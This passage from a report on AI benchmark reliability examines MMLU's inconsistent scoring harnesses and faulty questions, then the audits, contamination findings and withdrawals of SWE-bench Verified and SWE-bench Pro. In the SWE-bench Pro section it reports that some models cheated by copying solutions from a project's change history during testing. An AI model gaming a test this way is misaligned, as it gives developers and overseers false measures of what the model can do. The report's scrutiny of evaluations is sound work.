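COMET also has BLEU's labelling problem. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) notes that researchers have trouble reproducing COMET scores and comparing them across papers, much as they did with BLEU. Some developers are already switching to general-purpose language models as judges. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a November report on a family of translation models, averages the ratings of two such judges and checks them against human ratings from WMT's 2026 contest. Producing a comparable score will require the same versions of both models and the same instructions.

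## MMLU, a test with many versions and no maintainer

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice exam for language models, with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Different programs have given the same model MMLU scores 15 points apart, even though each question has four options and one correct letter, which should make scoring much easier than it is for translations. No single tool has standardized MMLU scoring as SacreBLEU largely did for BLEU. MMLU's lead author moved on to harder tests, and outsiders have tried to fix the software and the questions.

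*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU to test what a model had learned from its general training. The model therefore gets at most five sample questions with answers as preparation for the test. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. According to the paper, a high score would require "extensive world knowledge and problem solving ability," and the separate subject scores would help researchers find a model's blind spots.

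The best version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing and 34.5% for crowd workers without special training. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8% without giving the test to a group of experts. Where they could, they used the 95th-percentile score on the real exam, which was about 87% for the medical questions. For the other exams, they made what they called "an educated guess."

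Company executives later quoted the overall score as a general measure of quality. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) quotes Mark Zuckerberg boasting that a Llama model "is already around 82 MMLU," as if MMLU were a unit of measurement.

### One model, three scores

In 2023 Hugging Face ran a public ranking of open models, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. In a forum thread called *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one person pointed out that Meta had used custom prompts (the text given to the model) without disclosing them. Another ran LLaMA with HELM, Stanford University's evaluation software, and got close to the published score.

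Hugging Face then tested several models with three harnesses: HELM, the MMLU authors' original code, and the harness behind the leaderboard, which came from the nonprofit EleutherAI. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the results, some of which appear here as percentages:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
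| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon-40B ranked first of the four models in EleutherAI's harness and third in the other two. GPT-NeoX-20B's score was about seven points higher in the harness, clearly above the level of guessing, so the harness didn't lower every model's score.

The prompts differed slightly. The original code introduced the questions with a line naming the subject, which EleutherAI's harness left out. HELM and EleutherAI put "Question:" before each question, and EleutherAI also put "Choices:" before the options.

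The harnesses also had different ways of deciding which answer the model had chosen. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the correct answer is B, and the model gives "Zygote" a probability of 30%, "B" 25%, "A" 10%, and "C" and "D" less. (The percentages are invented, but Hugging Face used the same stray word in its explanation.)

- The original code compares only the four letters. B is the most likely of them, so the model gets the point.
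- HELM takes the most likely token of all, which is "Zygote," and marks the answer wrong.
- EleutherAI's harness compares whole answers, meaning the letter followed by the text of the option. If the model gives B's text a 2% chance of following the letter, the whole answer has a probability of 0.25 × 0.02, or 0.5%. If A's text has a 10% chance, A's total is 1%. The harness picks A and marks the answer wrong.

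The software adds log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities, and it can divide the sum by the number of tokens so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long.

Hugging Face didn't change these features one at a time, so its results can't show how much each one affected the scores. But the original code and HELM gave nearly the same scores despite their different prompts and rules, so the comparison of whole answers is the most likely main cause. EleutherAI's harness also mishandled spaces in LLaMA's input, which would help explain why LLaMA lost so many more points than Falcon.

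Volunteers changed EleutherAI's harness to match the original code. In a forum thread titled *i have proof that show the evals shouldn't be trusted*, Hugging Face staff reported that they had rerun all the models with the fixed version. Readers saw the corrected scores quickly because Hugging Face ran every test on the leaderboard itself and could replace the old ones.

Even then, some users couldn't reproduce the numbers. One asked for the exact version of the harness, ran it on LLaMA-7B and got 35.6%, where the leaderboard had shown 38.3%, according to the thread *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*. The method of combining subjects could also cause confusion. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated accuracy across all the questions, while a staff member explained in *MMLU reproducibility issue* (2023) that the leaderboard averaged the subject scores,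 so a subject with 100 questions counted as much as one with many more.

### Gemini Ultra and the human experts

On 6 December 2023 Google announced its Gemini models. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, wrote that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% and was "the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU." They mentioned a "new benchmark approach" but left the details to a technical report, Google's *Gemini*. The method works as follows:

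1. The model answers a question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time (a technique called chain of thought).
2. If enough of the 32 answers agree, the most common one counts.
3. If too few agree, the software ignores them all and uses the answer the model gives directly, without any reasoning.

Google chose the required level of agreement separately for each model, using MMLU's validation questions, which are separate from the test questions. It called the method uncertainty-routed chain of thought. The usual method was to show the model five sample questions and take a single answer. The report gives results for both, and an appendix adds a simple majority vote over 32 answers:

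| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five sample questions, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 answers, majority vote only | 85.0% | About 87.3% |
| 32 answers with uncertainty routing | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra trailed GPT-4 by 2.7 points under the usual method but led by the same margin under Google's. Routing added five points to Gemini Ultra's score and almost nothing to GPT-4's, which had already risen with the majority vote.

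Google was entitled to invent a better way of getting answers from its model, and it tested GPT-4 the same way in its technical report. Its product page was less fair. It compared Gemini's 90.0% with the 86.4% GPT-4 scored under the usual method, and mentioned only in a footnote that the prompting techniques differed. This made Gemini's lead look like 3.6 points, when it was 2.7 with both models tested the new way. The page also didn't show that GPT-4 scored higher when both were tested the usual way.

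The claim about human experts was weaker still. Gemini Ultra's exact score, 90.04%, was 0.24 points above the 89.8% estimate for human experts, a difference of about 34 of the 14,079 test questions. Since that estimate was partly a guess, the result couldn't show whether Gemini Ultra scored above or below human experts.

### Rerunning the developers' scores

Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, objected that Google's comparison wasn't controlled. They also reran MMLU on 25 models with prompts as similar as they could make them, and published every prompt and answer. Some scores differed from the developers' reported scores by as much as five points. Claude 2.1 fell from 78.5% to 73.5% and GPT-4 from 86.4% to 82.4%, while Llama 3 70B fell only from 79.5% to 79.3%.

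All eight models that outsiders could use only through a company's online service scored lower than their developers had reported, while 13 of the 17 models with downloadable weights scored higher. Closed developers may have inflated their results, and some may have chosen prompts that suited their own models, but there are also innocent explanations. Developers had sometimes tested private versions of their models, and HELM's prompts didn't suit every model. Claude 3, for instance, answered in full sentences until Mai and Liang told it to give only a letter.

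By then, outsiders couldn't apply the original scoring rule to some leading models, because services such as Anthropic's didn't reveal token probabilities. HELM therefore asked each model to write the letter of its answer. MMLU had no maintainer to decide whether this still counted as the same test, so each evaluator decided alone.

### Errors in the questions

All these harnesses used the same reference answers, many of which were wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. The experts found faults in more than 9% of the sample. Gema and colleagues adjusted for the different sizes of the subjects and estimated that 6.49% of all the benchmark's questions were faulty.

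Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions checked. About a third of the virology questions had a wrong reference answer. One of these answers was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. The 57% involves some judgement, since three annotators who checked virology agreed well but not perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

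Some faults probably arose when the students or their software copied questions from the source. In college chemistry, part of a long question sometimes became option A, which pushed the real option D off the list. An econometrics question referred to "equation 16" without including it. Many law questions were based on American law but didn't specify the jurisdiction.

These faults matter more now that scores are high. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, a range so narrow that the differences could be noise. If 6.49% of the questions are faulty, a model that knew every subject perfectly might score no more than about 93.5%, unless it matched some of the wrong answers by luck or memory. Gema and colleagues suspect memory in some cases, because several models did at least as well on the faulty questions in law and formal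 logic as on the sound ones.

The audit is less convincing on how much the errors change rankings. In virology, one Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th place to joint first once the faulty questions were removed. But only 43 questions remained, and the ten models compared scored between 0.86 and 0.93, which is 37 to 40 correct answers. In human sexuality, GPT-4 fell from 0.91 to 0.43. Removing faulty questions can't explain that fall, because about 84 of the 100 would have to be faulty. The two scores more likely came from runs that differed in some other way, which would make this another harness problem.

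### Maintenance and replacements

Reuel and colleagues gave MMLU the lowest usability score of the 24 benchmarks they assessed, 5.5 out of 15. The average was 8.7, and GPQA got 11.0. They judged maintenance by whether someone had checked the code in the past year, whether users had a working channel for feedback, and whether the benchmark listed a contact person. The usability score also covers documentation and implementation, so poor maintenance alone doesn't account for the 5.5. Each criterion has equal weight, so naming a contact person counts as much as supplying a script to reproduce the results.

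MLCommons, the industry group behind MLPerf, rated MMLU more favorably. Its assessment, *MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding)*, gives the benchmark 3.83 out of 5 overall, with full marks for the dataset but only 2 for the software. The dataset score reflects how easily people can find and reuse the data. Neither assessment checked whether the benchmark's answers were right, so a benchmark could score well on both and still have a section as flawed as MMLU's virology section.

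Gema and colleagues released their checked questions as a separate dataset, MMLU-Redux, with labels for each type of error, and did not change the answers in MMLU itself. Evaluators who want the corrections have to use MMLU-Redux, but it covers only 5,700 questions, so its scores aren't directly comparable with older MMLU scores.

MMLU-Pro is a harder test that keeps "MMLU" in its name. According to a guide by sumitkant, it has about 12,000 questions in 14 subject areas and ten options per question, so guessing scores about 10%, compared with 25% on MMLU. An 80% on MMLU-Pro is therefore a better result than an 80% on MMLU, but a reader who sees only "MMLU" in a headline may not know which test a company used.

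Versions in other languages also vary. Google's Gemini report lists a translated MMLU among its tests, and a translation made from the original file would carry over its wrong answers and its questions on American law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Chinese Understanding* (Zeng, 2023) introduced a separate test for Chinese models. Despite its similar name, it covers only medicine, law, psychology and education, so its scores aren't comparable to English MMLU scores.

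The Open LLM Leaderboard came closest to giving open models a common version of MMLU. According to Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, it started as an internal tool and became a way for people to discover models. In 2024 Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's tests. Its post *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached human baselines on MMLU and two other benchmarks, and that some newer models showed signs of contamination. The second leaderboard used MMLU-Pro. Some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, but several benchmarks changed at once, so MMLU's faults can't explain all of the movement.

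The new leaderboard caused further confusion by rescaling scores so that guessing earned zero. In *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user got 18.61 on MMLU-Pro for a Llama 2 model that the leaderboard listed at 9.57. The two scores are equivalent, because guessing earns 10% on MMLU-Pro and (18.61 − 10) ÷ 90 is 9.57%. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in 2025, so open models lost even this common reference.

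People still run the original MMLU. Verma used it for the 2026 harness experiments described earlier. MASEval's *MMLU*, the documentation for an evaluation library, covers all 57 subjects and warns that nobody has yet checked the library's results against the original code. The 2023 repair to EleutherAI's harness reached anyone who updated the software, but it doesn't help people who write a new implementation, and only those who switch datasets get the corrected answers. Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, later co-authored Humanity's Last Exam.

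### Recording how each score was made

Every Eval Ever, a project by researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and many other institutions, assumes that people will keep using different harnesses and tries to record which one produced each score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) describes a standard file that records who ran a test, which model they used, how they accessed it, their settings, and how to read the metric. The file can also include the model's answer to every question. Converters produce these files automatically from the logs of HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect, the UK government's evaluation software.

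The database keeps conflicting results. It lists both scores for LLaMA-65B, 63.7 and 48.8, as valid records and shows the different harnesses used. Contributors can't quietly overwrite a record, and they correct mistakes through an explicit notice.

To see whether such records help, Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM and compared the results with HELM's published ones, question by question. On one test, the two runs had used different questions because a change in the data software had reordered the rows. On another, one model's published answers were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers. An overall score would have hidden both problems. But the records didn't always show why results differed, especially when nobody had noted how the model was served.

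By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* later put the total at about 230,000 results. These figures measure how much contributors have collected, often from existing papers and leaderboards, and are little evidence of how many developers have changed their own reporting.

Records often omit the settings. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records gave the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and 23% gave the maximum reply length. The service or software that ran the model appeared in 27% of records when each format counted equally, but in only 2% of all individual results, because the largest sources tended to omit it.

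SacreBLEU avoids this problem by printing its label when it calculates the score. Every Eval Ever can do something similar when an evaluator submits a complete log, but the settings behind a number copied from an old paper may be permanently lost. The project accepts incomplete records to preserve these results and marks what is missing, but it can't make a company supply the rest.

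## SWE-bench, revised and then abandoned by one of its users

SWE-bench tests whether an AI model can fix problems in real software. Researchers at Princeton University released it in 2023. OpenAI was using it to test its own models and paid for a corrected version in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI advised everyone to stop using that version and recommended a replacement made by Scale AI, but it withdrew the recommendation five months later. Unlike MMLU, SWE-bench had a user with enough money to check the tasks and enough influence to be heard, though OpenAI also sells models that compete on the test.

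### How a task works

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Someone who finds a bug or wants a change describes it in a post called an issue. A programmer then proposes changes to the code in a pull request, which often includes tests (short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should). If the project's maintainers approve the changes, they merge them.

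SWE-bench's creators collected issues that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source projects written in Python. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the benchmark turns an issue into a task:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It doesn't see the tests or the human solution.
2. The model edits the code. Programmers call the resulting set of changes a patch.
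3. The harness runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, to check whether the patch solves the issue.
4. The harness also runs tests that passed both before and after the human fix, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.
5. The model gets the point only if all these tests pass.

The score is reported as the percentage of issues resolved, but strictly it measures how often a model's patch passed tests written for a different patch. Buyers have taken it to mean much more. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation, concludes that the model can handle incoming bug reports, and reorganises a team around it. Ganhotra also cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs that found outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing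 a model.

### The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI first took an interest in SWE-bench for safety reasons. It used the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks from its models, as one sign of how much a model could do without human help. Impossible tasks make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

Some of the tasks were close to impossible. In one, a user of the machine learning library scikit-learn had noticed that the software ignored a setting called `copy`. The hidden test required a warning that the setting would be removed, worded exactly as the project's programmers had agreed in a discussion the model couldn't see.

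OpenAI hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 tasks. Three of them checked each task separately, and OpenAI discarded the task if any of the three found a serious problem. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks. It chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many of the hard ones as it could, and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

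The handover was careful. Two of SWE-bench's creators, Carlos Jimenez and John Yang, co-wrote the announcement that SWE-bench Verified superseded the original set. OpenAI also published the reviewers' labels for every task, so anyone who thought the filter too strict could select tasks differently.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Dropping hard tasks could alone have caused that rise, so OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long the reviewers thought a programmer would need. Scores had also risen within the groups, as one would expect if the discarded tasks had been unfair rather than just difficult. Verified still tested mostly small jobs. The reviewers estimated that only 45 of its 500 tasks would take an experienced programmer more than an hour. OpenAI also warned in its announcement that models trained on internet text had probably seen material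 from the tasks.

### Narrow tests and wide tests

Verified scores became standard in launch announcements. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. If an engineer reported a fault, another team checked it. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

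| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A narrow test accepts only one way of writing a correct solution. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue was a request for diagrams that show the type of each variable. The human programmer had written a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests loaded it by name. The issue didn't mention that name, so a model that solved the problem but called its function something else would fail.

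A wide test checks for things that the issue didn't ask for. One pull request in SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark described only one of the bugs to models but tested for all three fixes. Models often fixed that bug and still failed.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported it as the share of all the benchmark's tasks that were faulty, but the 82 faulty tasks were 16.4% of Verified's 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved every other task would score 83.6%, so the best model, at 80.9%, seemed to have less than three points left to gain.

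SWE-bench's creators had estimated a higher ceiling, between 87% and 95%, according to Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with two members of the OpenAI team. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where the research institute publishes its own runs of the benchmark, mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks had errors. Part of the gap may exist because OpenAI's reviewers counted tasks that were "extremely difficult or impossible," which could include very hard tasks that had no errors.

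In 2024, 82 bad tasks got past three reviewers each, even though any one reviewer could reject a task. Olivia Watkins of OpenAI told Latent Space that faults are much easier to find when a capable model has made a serious attempt at the task and the reviewer can see where it failed. No such model existed in 2024. But reviewing failed attempts misses tasks with tests so weak that almost any patch passes. Such a task would have been easy for o3, so it would never have entered the audit.

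### Models that remembered the answers

OpenAI's other reason for withdrawing Verified was contamination. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. One came from Django, a tool for building websites. Its tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a setting of that name in about version 4.1, and its solution included the setting.

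OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had each task's description, tests and human solution, and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. All three models could reproduce details of some fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash Preview output the essential lines of a fix when given only the task's ID.

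Because an examiner who knows the answer might reveal it, OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks. The examples are convincing evidence that each of these models had trained on some of the material. They don't show how much this raised anyone's score, because OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model remembered. They also don't show that anyone cheated. Benchmark authors can put a marker string in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data, but these tasks come from public code that has no marker and that every developer wants to train on.

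Contamination does more damage when the tests are narrow. Suppose two models program equally well and both solve the pylint issue, but only the one that remembers the name `get_annotation` passes the tests. This kind of recall could decide the order near the top of the ranking, where a few tasks separate the leaders.

### The original authors' reply

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, responded in April 2026 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. He wrote that Anthropic had saturated the benchmark with a score of 93.9%, but that everyone else still had room to improve. He added that all benchmarks saturate eventually and that his team was already building others, including CodeClash, in which models compete against each other.

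Other users objected that Press had answered the wrong complaint. OpenAI had criticized the benchmark for unfair tests and leaked answers, and his post addressed neither. One user also noted that a score of 93.9% shouldn't have been possible if the audit was right. The arithmetic supports this, since 93.9% is about 469 tasks. Even if Anthropic's model solved all 418 tasks that OpenAI hadn't faulted, it must also have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones.

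This could have happened in several ways. The model might have remembered the fixes, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`, or guessed what the tests required from the style of the surrounding code. Or OpenAI's engineers might have been too quick to call some tasks unfair. Someone could find out by looking at how the model solved the 82 tasks, but OpenAI didn't publish a list of them.

In June, Press (2026) disputed the claim that public data makes the benchmark invalid, pointing out that the first models to attempt it scored close to zero even though the code was already public. That is a good argument against dismissing every benchmark built from public material, but a weaker defence of Verified in 2026, because newer models have demonstrably memorized some of the fixes. A Hacker News user offered what seems to me the most sensible reading of the scores, which is that a model at 90% is surely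 better than one at 40%, but nobody can tell whether a model at 93% is a better programmer than one at 90%.

### What maintainers think of a passing patch

OpenAI's audit dealt with good patches that fail the benchmark's tests. In March 2026 the research nonprofit METR studied the opposite error, bad patches that pass. It asked four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified to review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the patches in the main analysis had passed the benchmark's tests.

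The maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. To make that adjustment, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged, without telling the maintainers which were which. The maintainers approved only 68% of those 47, so METR counted 68% approval as a score of 100%. A model whose patches won approval 34% of the time would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%.

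On this scale the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points lower than the benchmark's. The 68% is uncertain, since with 47 patches the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. But the gap was there without any adjustment too, and was larger, at 35 points.

Some rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the code, and some didn't fix the issue, although they had passed all the tests. METR made the comparison easier for the models by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a programmer to supply. But it was harder for the models in that each had one attempt, while a human programmer can revise a patch after the maintainers comment on it. METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems.

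METR's study is also a small check on OpenAI's audit. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a patch worth merging for only one task. If unfair tests often rejected good patches, one might expect more. But 27 tasks from three projects is a small sample, and some of those patches may have been bad enough to fail even a fair test. OpenAI showed only that the tests could reject a correct patch, which doesn't mean they had rejected one on every faulty task.

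### SWE-bench Pro and the second audit

When OpenAI abandoned Verified, it recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead, which Scale AI had built from larger changes to a wider range of software. OpenAI had also questioned models about Pro's tasks and found a few milder signs of contamination, but no model could recite a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro and explains why in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. According to that account, the public part of Pro has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.

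OpenAI had not yet given Pro's tests the kind of review it had just given Verified's, but it published one in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that used the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the code and investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed every flagged task and marked 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

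Some of the faults had also appeared in Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

If all the broken tasks were like that one, no model could have scored much above 73%, or above 66% by the engineers' count. Yet the top score had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The best model had passed about 587 of the 731 tasks, so some of those must have been broken:

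| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| All other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Fewest broken tasks the best model can have passed | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks whose main fault was weak tests | About 30 | About 69 |
| Fewest passes on tasks with other faults | About 26 | About 36 |

Weak tests, which OpenAI calls "low-coverage," explain part of this. They check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass, which raises scores. But even if the best model passed every task with such tests, it must also have passed a few dozen tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading.

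It may have made lucky guesses or remembered the original fix. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had cheated in a simpler way, by copying the solution from the project's change history, which they could access during the test. Epoch AI guards against this in its own runs of Verified by deleting the part of the history that comes after the issue.

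Errors in both directions are harder to correct for than errors in one. With Verified, a reader could at least assume that unfair tests lowered scores and contamination raised them. In Pro, the tests themselves err both ways, so nobody can estimate the net effect without knowing which tasks each model passed. The 30% is also only an estimate of what the filter could find. OpenAI does not report having engineers review a sample of the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

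OpenAI retracted its recommendation and named no replacement. It called for experienced programmers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, because maintainers write tests to check one particular change, not every possible solution. The original authors had signed the 2024 revision, but OpenAI alone signed both withdrawals. The Decoder quotes no response from Scale AI.

### A steward that competes on the test

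Few university groups could have afforded these audits. The two in 2026 required more than 2,200 reviews, because six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks and five reviewed each of 286. There had already been 5,100 reviews in 2024. Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI who worked on Verified, said of the original three reviews per task that "maybe we should have done more." For Press and his colleagues, building a new benchmark may well have been cheaper than repairing the old one.

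But a company that ranks below its competitors on a test has a reason to criticise it. In February The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals, especially open models, look better than they are. The timing of the July retraction looked worse. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates it to 8 July, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a reposted Chinese news item, reports that users accused OpenAI of changing the exam because it couldn't bear to lose. According to its headline, Grok 4.5 had just overtaken OpenAI.

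OpenAI did stand to gain from the retraction. Its coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Pro, and when Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another test, DeepSWE, the agent rose from 65 to 76 points in the index and passed one of Anthropic's entries. However, Artificial Analysis made that change on its own, about three weeks before OpenAI's retraction and for a different reason. OpenAI had also recommended Pro in February when, as Latent Space pointed out, its models were far from the top of it, so it probably wasn't choosing benchmarks only to make itself look good.

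I think the faults are real, but self-interest could still have influenced when OpenAI looked for them and when it announced them. Readers wouldn't have to guess about motives if they could check the work. OpenAI released its reviewers' labels for every task in 2024, but Ganhotra notes that it published findings twice in 2026 without the labels. Withholding them would have protected very little, since the tasks and their solutions were already public.

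The labels would also have been useful immediately, because Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* holds the results of 134 AI systems on each of the 500 tasks. With a list of the 82 faulty tasks, anyone could rescore all 134 systems on the other 418 and see whether the ranking changed. This would show how much the unfair tests had mattered, though it wouldn't remove the contamination.

### What a proper withdrawal would include

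*Deprecating Benchmarks*, which San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues presented at a workshop in July 2025, had already set out a procedure for retiring a benchmark. It lists seven reasons to consider deprecation: saturation, contamination, statistical bias, frequent errors in the answers or labels, a task that no longer matters, assumptions that no longer hold, and a change in what the task or its labels mean. The paper sets no numerical thresholds and compares the list to case law, which develops as people apply it.

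Verified qualified on at least two of these grounds, contamination and errors, and was close to a third, saturation. Pro qualified on errors. The framework also covers what to publish, and there OpenAI did less well:

| What the framework asks for | Verified, February 2026 | Pro, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, with evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Which tasks are affected | A few examples | A few examples |
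| A replacement, if one exists | Pro | None named |
| How to interpret past results | Recent gains are unreliable | "Carefully examine results" |
| A contact person | None | None |
| A way to appeal | None | None |

The right to appeal matters most for SWE-bench Pro, because Scale AI built it and OpenAI was an outsider. San Joaquin and colleagues want outside bodies that deprecate a benchmark to consult its developers, use independent experts, and consider removing only the bad tasks. The outside bodies they had in mind were government agencies, industry panels and public-interest groups. They expected AI companies to be reluctant to retire a benchmark that made their models look good, but didn't plan for a company acting alone against a test that a competitor favoured.

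Consulting more people wouldn't guarantee a good replacement. San Joaquin and colleagues wrote an illustrative, partly fictional deprecation notice for the original SWE-bench, using real figures from OpenAI's 2024 review. The notice recommended SWE-bench Verified as the alternative, but OpenAI withdrew that benchmark seven months after the workshop.

Ganhotra's proposed rule for anyone who publishes a score is "no leaderboard without an audit trail." The audit trail should accompany the score wherever it appears and state who reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what anyone did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would report a separate score for that part. An audit trail would have let Scale AI answer OpenAI task by task. But the rule is only a proposed norm, and the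 companies that would have to follow it can still publish scores without an audit trail.

### Who kept using the tests

After OpenAI stopped quoting Verified, it couldn't make other labs do the same. Anthropic still reported it two months after the withdrawal, in its April announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, along with SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version. In a footnote, Anthropic said that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in all three. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 the same month, it marked its SWE-bench Pro score with an asterisk and a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization." Ganhotra, who collected these footnotes, complained in November that the labs knew enough to qualify their headline numbers but kept reporting them anyway.

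The footnotes are still better than most of the launch tables described earlier, because a careful reader learns from them that there is a problem, though not how much of the score to discount.

Independent evaluators disagreed about what to do with Verified. The Stanford AIMS Lab's database lists it as not saturated. Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" but continues to publish results, with version numbers and a log of changes. Epoch runs 484 of the 500 tasks, leaving out 16 that don't run reliably on its computers. It notes that OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that solves 358 of 477 tasks scores 75%, but its score on all 500 could be from 71.6% to 76.2%, depending on the 23 missing tasks. The effect of leaving out tasks is often smaller in practice. Epoch calculated that leaving out its own 16 would change one GPT-5 Mini result by only a tenth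 of a point.

Some companies have moved to tests that outsiders can't examine. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement included a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)," with no results for other companies' models and no explanation of how OpenAI had chosen or checked the tasks. Keeping the tasks private guards against leaks, but it also prevents rivals from examining OpenAI's test as OpenAI examined Scale AI's.

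Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, tries to measure whether a patch is good enough to merge, which is what METR's maintainers were judging. It uses grading criteria from open-source maintainers. A patch that fails an essential criterion gets zero, and other patches get a weighted score for correctness and design. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, so the test isn't close to saturation. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so this benchmark, too, belongs to a company with a product to compare.

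## Chatbot Arena, a university project that became a company

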